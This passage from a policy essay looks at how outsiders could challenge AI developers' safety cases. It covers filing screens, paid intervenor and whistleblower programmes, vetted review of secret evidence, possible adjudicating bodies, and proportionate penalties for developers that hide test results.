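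The screen also does more harm when the flaws it misses are more dangerous. It saves the adjudicator 57.6 units but rejects 1.4 valid challenges on average. If catching a flaw is worth more than about 41 units, or roughly $2 million in this example, reviewing every filing is better. Catching a flaw that could lead to a mass killing is worth far more than that. But if every filing that mentioned a mass killing automatically got a full review, every challenger would mention one. A second clerk could instead check any rejected filing that alleged severe harm.

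These results assume that no two challengers find the same flaw. If interested parties had already found all four flaws that disinterested people reported, letting anyone file without a screen would reduce the gain from 100 to 90, because the adjudicator would do ten more reviews and learn nothing new. The example also assumes that opening the process doesn't attract many more invalid complaints. Another 170 would eliminate the gain from unscreened open filing, but with the screen they would reduce the gain by only 68 units, to 131.6.

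### Paying for challenges in the public interest

The statistician who disputes the chat assistant's estimated risk of a mass killing may be unable to work on the argument unpaid for three months. Electricity customers have a similar problem. A company that wants to raise its prices can hire lawyers and experts and recover the cost from its customers, while each customer who objects stands to save only a few dollars a month.

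Thirteen American states have programs that pay outsiders, known as intervenors, for taking part in cases before utility regulators. In California, an intervenor can claim its reasonable costts after the regulator has made its decision. A judge then reviews the record to determine whether the intervenor made a "substantial contribution", which generally means that its evidence or arguments materially helped the decision-maker. The utility pays, and its customers ultimately bear the cost. California sets no limit on how much an intervenor can receive.

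The largest recipient is The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group. Sforza, a reporter for the Orange County Register, found that the group requested $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and received $24.8 million. By its own accounting, the group saved Californians hundreds of millions of dollars over the same period.

Payment can be slow and hard to predict. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) shows that the Green Power Institute, a renewable energy group, claimed $69,125 in February 2025. The commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute* (2026) awarded it $32,219 in September 2026. Another version of the decision put the figure at $15,208, less than half that amount, for the same work. A small organization can't plan around payments this unpredictable. One intervenor brought its banker to meet a state's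 commissioners, hoping the bank would lend against the expected payment.

Late payment favors groups that already have money and experience. A 2013 state audit found that some groups in California got 90 to 100 percent of their revenue from intervenor compensation. The state has a separate program for insurance rates, and Araullo reports in *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows* that one group received $1.43 million from it in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. The program came under scrutiny as insurers began to pull back from the wildfire-prone state, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026). Such dominance gives one group a great deal of influence over which objections the regulator hears, though it doesn't prove that the group's work is poor, because expertise takes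 years to build.

Payment also gives people a financial reason to file. Some people Westbrook and colleagues interviewed said that intervenors occasionally join a case only for the money, or repeat each other's arguments without adding any analysis. Strict conditions can keep such intervenors out, but they can also leave a program unused. Colorado has had a compensation law since 1996 and has never paid anyone under it. Illinois at first paid only intervenors who persuaded the regulator to adopt at least one of their findings, but has since dropped that requirement.

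Michigan pays intervenors during the case. A five-person board awards about $2.1 million a year, and its members may not have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups seeking money. A group can collect up to 85 percent of its grant as it spends the money, and gets the rest after the board approves its final report. In one case, the electricity company DTE asked to raise household rates by 13.9 percent. Two groups with grants opposed the request, and the final increase was 6.38 percent.

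The board credits its grants with savings far larger than their cost. These estimates come from the body that awards the grants, so they deserve some caution. The board also lists the same $124 million saving from one rate case beside two different groups, so adding up the column would count it twice. Westbrook and two other contributors work for the Environmental Defense Fund or with groups that want more public participation in these cases, so they also have reason to favor the programs. Even so, the grants would have paid for themselves if they had produced only a small fraction of the estimated savings.

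AI developers could pay a compulsory levy in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could use it to fund challengers. At $40,000 each, a fund the size of Michigan's would support about 50 challenges a year. The board should pay for useful work even when the challenge fails. If the statistician's objection led the developer to calculate the risk from groups for the first time, the public would still have learned something even if the result was reassuring.

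### Rewards for informants

Grants suit people who can analyze evidence but not those who risk their careers to reveal it. The False Claims Act lets an informant sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Employees who exposed healthcare fraud have received large awards under the Act.

In the 12 months to September 2025, defendants in cases under the Act agreed to pay, or courts ordered them to pay, more than $6.8 billion, a record for one year, according to the US Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B Fiscal Year 2025*. The total since 1986 is more than $85 billion. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) reports that more than $5.3 billion of the year's total came from informants' suits. The government hasn't collected all of the year's total, which includes a $1.6 billion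 verdict against the drug company Janssen, which had appealed, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026).

Informants filed 1,297 suits that year, about a third more than the year before. The Justice Department has to investigate each one and decide whether to take it over, so larger rewards can add to its work by attracting more suits. Because the reward grows with the fraud, an informant may have a reason to let the fraud continue, although the law discourages waiting by barring later suits over the same facts. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that informants' suits were unconstitutional because they gave informants the power of government officers without a proper appointment, though other courts had upheld such suits.

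The False Claims Act covers AI safety claims only where they cost the government money. An engineer might be able to sue if a developer won a federal contract by lying about a safeguard. The same lie about a model used only inside the company would bring no recovery, and so no reward, even if the danger were greater. Giving whistleblowers a share of penalties under California's SB 53 wouldn't help much either. At False Claims Act rates of 15 to 30 percent, their share of the maximum penalty for a violation would be $150,000 to $300,000. A senior engineer at a frontier developer could lose that much in a year without a job.

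### How outsiders can challenge secret evidence

Anyone can look for gaps in the public part of a safety case. An outsider's objection is harder to handle when it is a good one but concerns something only the developer can see. Suppose the developer of the chat assistant says it has estimated the chance of an attack, but withholds the details because they could help an attacker. The statistician suspects the estimate covers only attackers working alone.

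The statistician could file a challenge that describes the suspected error and proposes recalculating the yearly risk for groups of three in which one person has laboratory training. A vetted reviewer with access to the full safety case would then do the calculation. If the risk rose from one in ten million to one in 400,000, the adjudicator could announce that the objection was correct and that the risk exceeded the company's limit, without publishing the details of the attack.

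The statistician can raise an objection without seeing the secret evidence, so the reviewer doesn't have to think of every objection alone. But the reviewer might misunderstand the objection or test it carelessly, so the statistician should get written reasons for a rejection and be able to ask at least one follow-up question. The developer should also publish a list of what it has withheld and which steps of its argument depend on it, so that outsiders don't have to guess what to ask about.

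Secrecy alone doesn't make this impossible. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict conditions. They also recommend giving a company a formal chance to correct factual errors in an audit without letting it influence the conclusions. The same rule would work for the reviewer's answer to the statistician.

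The reviewer also needs a guaranteed right of access. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. This is a reason to keep the most sensitive evidence at each developer and send reviewers there, so that one theft couldn't expose it all.

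### Choosing who decides

The developer should usually have the first chance to respond to a challenge, because it knows its own model best, can answer within days, and can correct an obvious mistake without anyone else's help. But it has a large stake in the answer, so a challenger who disagrees needs to be able to appeal to someone else.

An industry body would have less at stake in any one dispute and could still draw on the developers' expertise. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that supervises American brokerage firms under federal oversight. Frontier developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would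 have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis wants outside experts on the board and outside auditors to help with the tests, but his essay describes no way for the public to challenge a passing result.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings, a system that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to protect its independence by having more public than industry members on its board, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The Council recommends that only neutral sources fund the writing of safety standards, while developers could pay for shared testing tools. Whoever decides challenges needs at least as much protection. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary payments, because a developer that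 lost a case couldn't respond by reducing its payments.

By September the developers had a less independent plan. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies then planned to launch their own body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had yet specified its enforcement powers.

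Its membership was also unsettled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be assessed in the first round. Some people in the industry worried that the body would make it harder for competitors, especially open-model developers, to influence the standards. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was among the people discussed for scientific adviser, though the companies had not approached everyone on the list. If Barnes took the job and METR applied for certification, someone else would have to handle the application.

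An industry body could probably judge whether one member had broken a shared standard, since the other members would have no reason to protect that member and some reason to expose it. The body would be much less reliable if the challenge were that the standard itself was too weak, because every member that had relied on the standard would want the challenge to fail.

A government regulator can order a company to hand over evidence rather than rely on its goodwill. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a framework modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation. However, most people who can test frontier models work in the private sector, and a regulator would have to compete with very high salaries to hire them. A regulator could also be slow. The highway safety agency took about a year to reject the petition about Tesla's cars, and an AI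 developer might replace its model several times in a year. Political pressure is another concern. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

Courts are the most independent of the four. Federal judges serve for life and can compel companies to produce evidence. But few judges have technical training, and a contested case can last for years. Courts are better suited to checking whether a regulator considered the evidence and followed its own rules than to deciding whether a biology exam measures the right skill.

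A process with several steps can combine these strengths. The developer could have ten days to answer a challenge. If the challenger was not satisfied, a panel of experts chosen by a regulator and paid from the levy could decide within a month. The experts would have to disclose their ties to the developer and the challenger. Either side could ask a court to review how the panel reached its decision. This would still be too slow for some releases, but faster than a lawsuit and more independent than a committee of developers.

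### What should follow a successful challenge

A successful challenge achieves little if the developer can ignore it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's examples include a requirement to fix the problems testers find and a clear decision about who is responsible for fixing them.

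The response should depend on what the challenger has shown. If a safety case leaves out a definition or contains an arithmetic mistake, the developer should correct it publicly and say whether the safety case's conclusion has changed. If someone shows that better-worded prompts raise the assistant's exam score, the developer should have to repeat the test, preferably with an outsider running it. Neither response requires the developer to stop selling the assistant.

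A delay is harder to justify. Suppose postponing a release by a week costs the developer $10 million. In the invented example, 13 percent of unscreened challenges were valid, so a week's delay for every challenge would be worthwhile only if it prevented about $79 million of harm in each valid case. Among challenges that passed the screen, 30 percent were valid, which lowers the required figure to $33 million. An adjudicator should therefore order a delay only after a first look at the evidence, and mainly when the harm would be severe and irreversible, as with the release of a dangerous model's weights. The 30-day review that Hassabis proposed would leave time for this if developers published their safety cases when it began.

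Restrictions on a model already in use should also be proportionate to the danger. After the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5, an adjudicator with its own testers might have asked for a new filter instead of imposing controls that took the model away from every user.

Penalties should be reserved for developers that lie or hide results. If every successful challenge led to a fine, developers would protect themselves by making vaguer claims that are harder to challenge. But a fine for hiding results has to be large enough to deter it. Suppose a developer could save $40 million by concealing a failed test and avoiding a delay, with a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $400 million for concealment to lose money on average, which is far more than SB 53 allows for a violation. If rewards for informants raised the chance of getting caught to 50 percent, a fine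 of just over $80 million would be enough.
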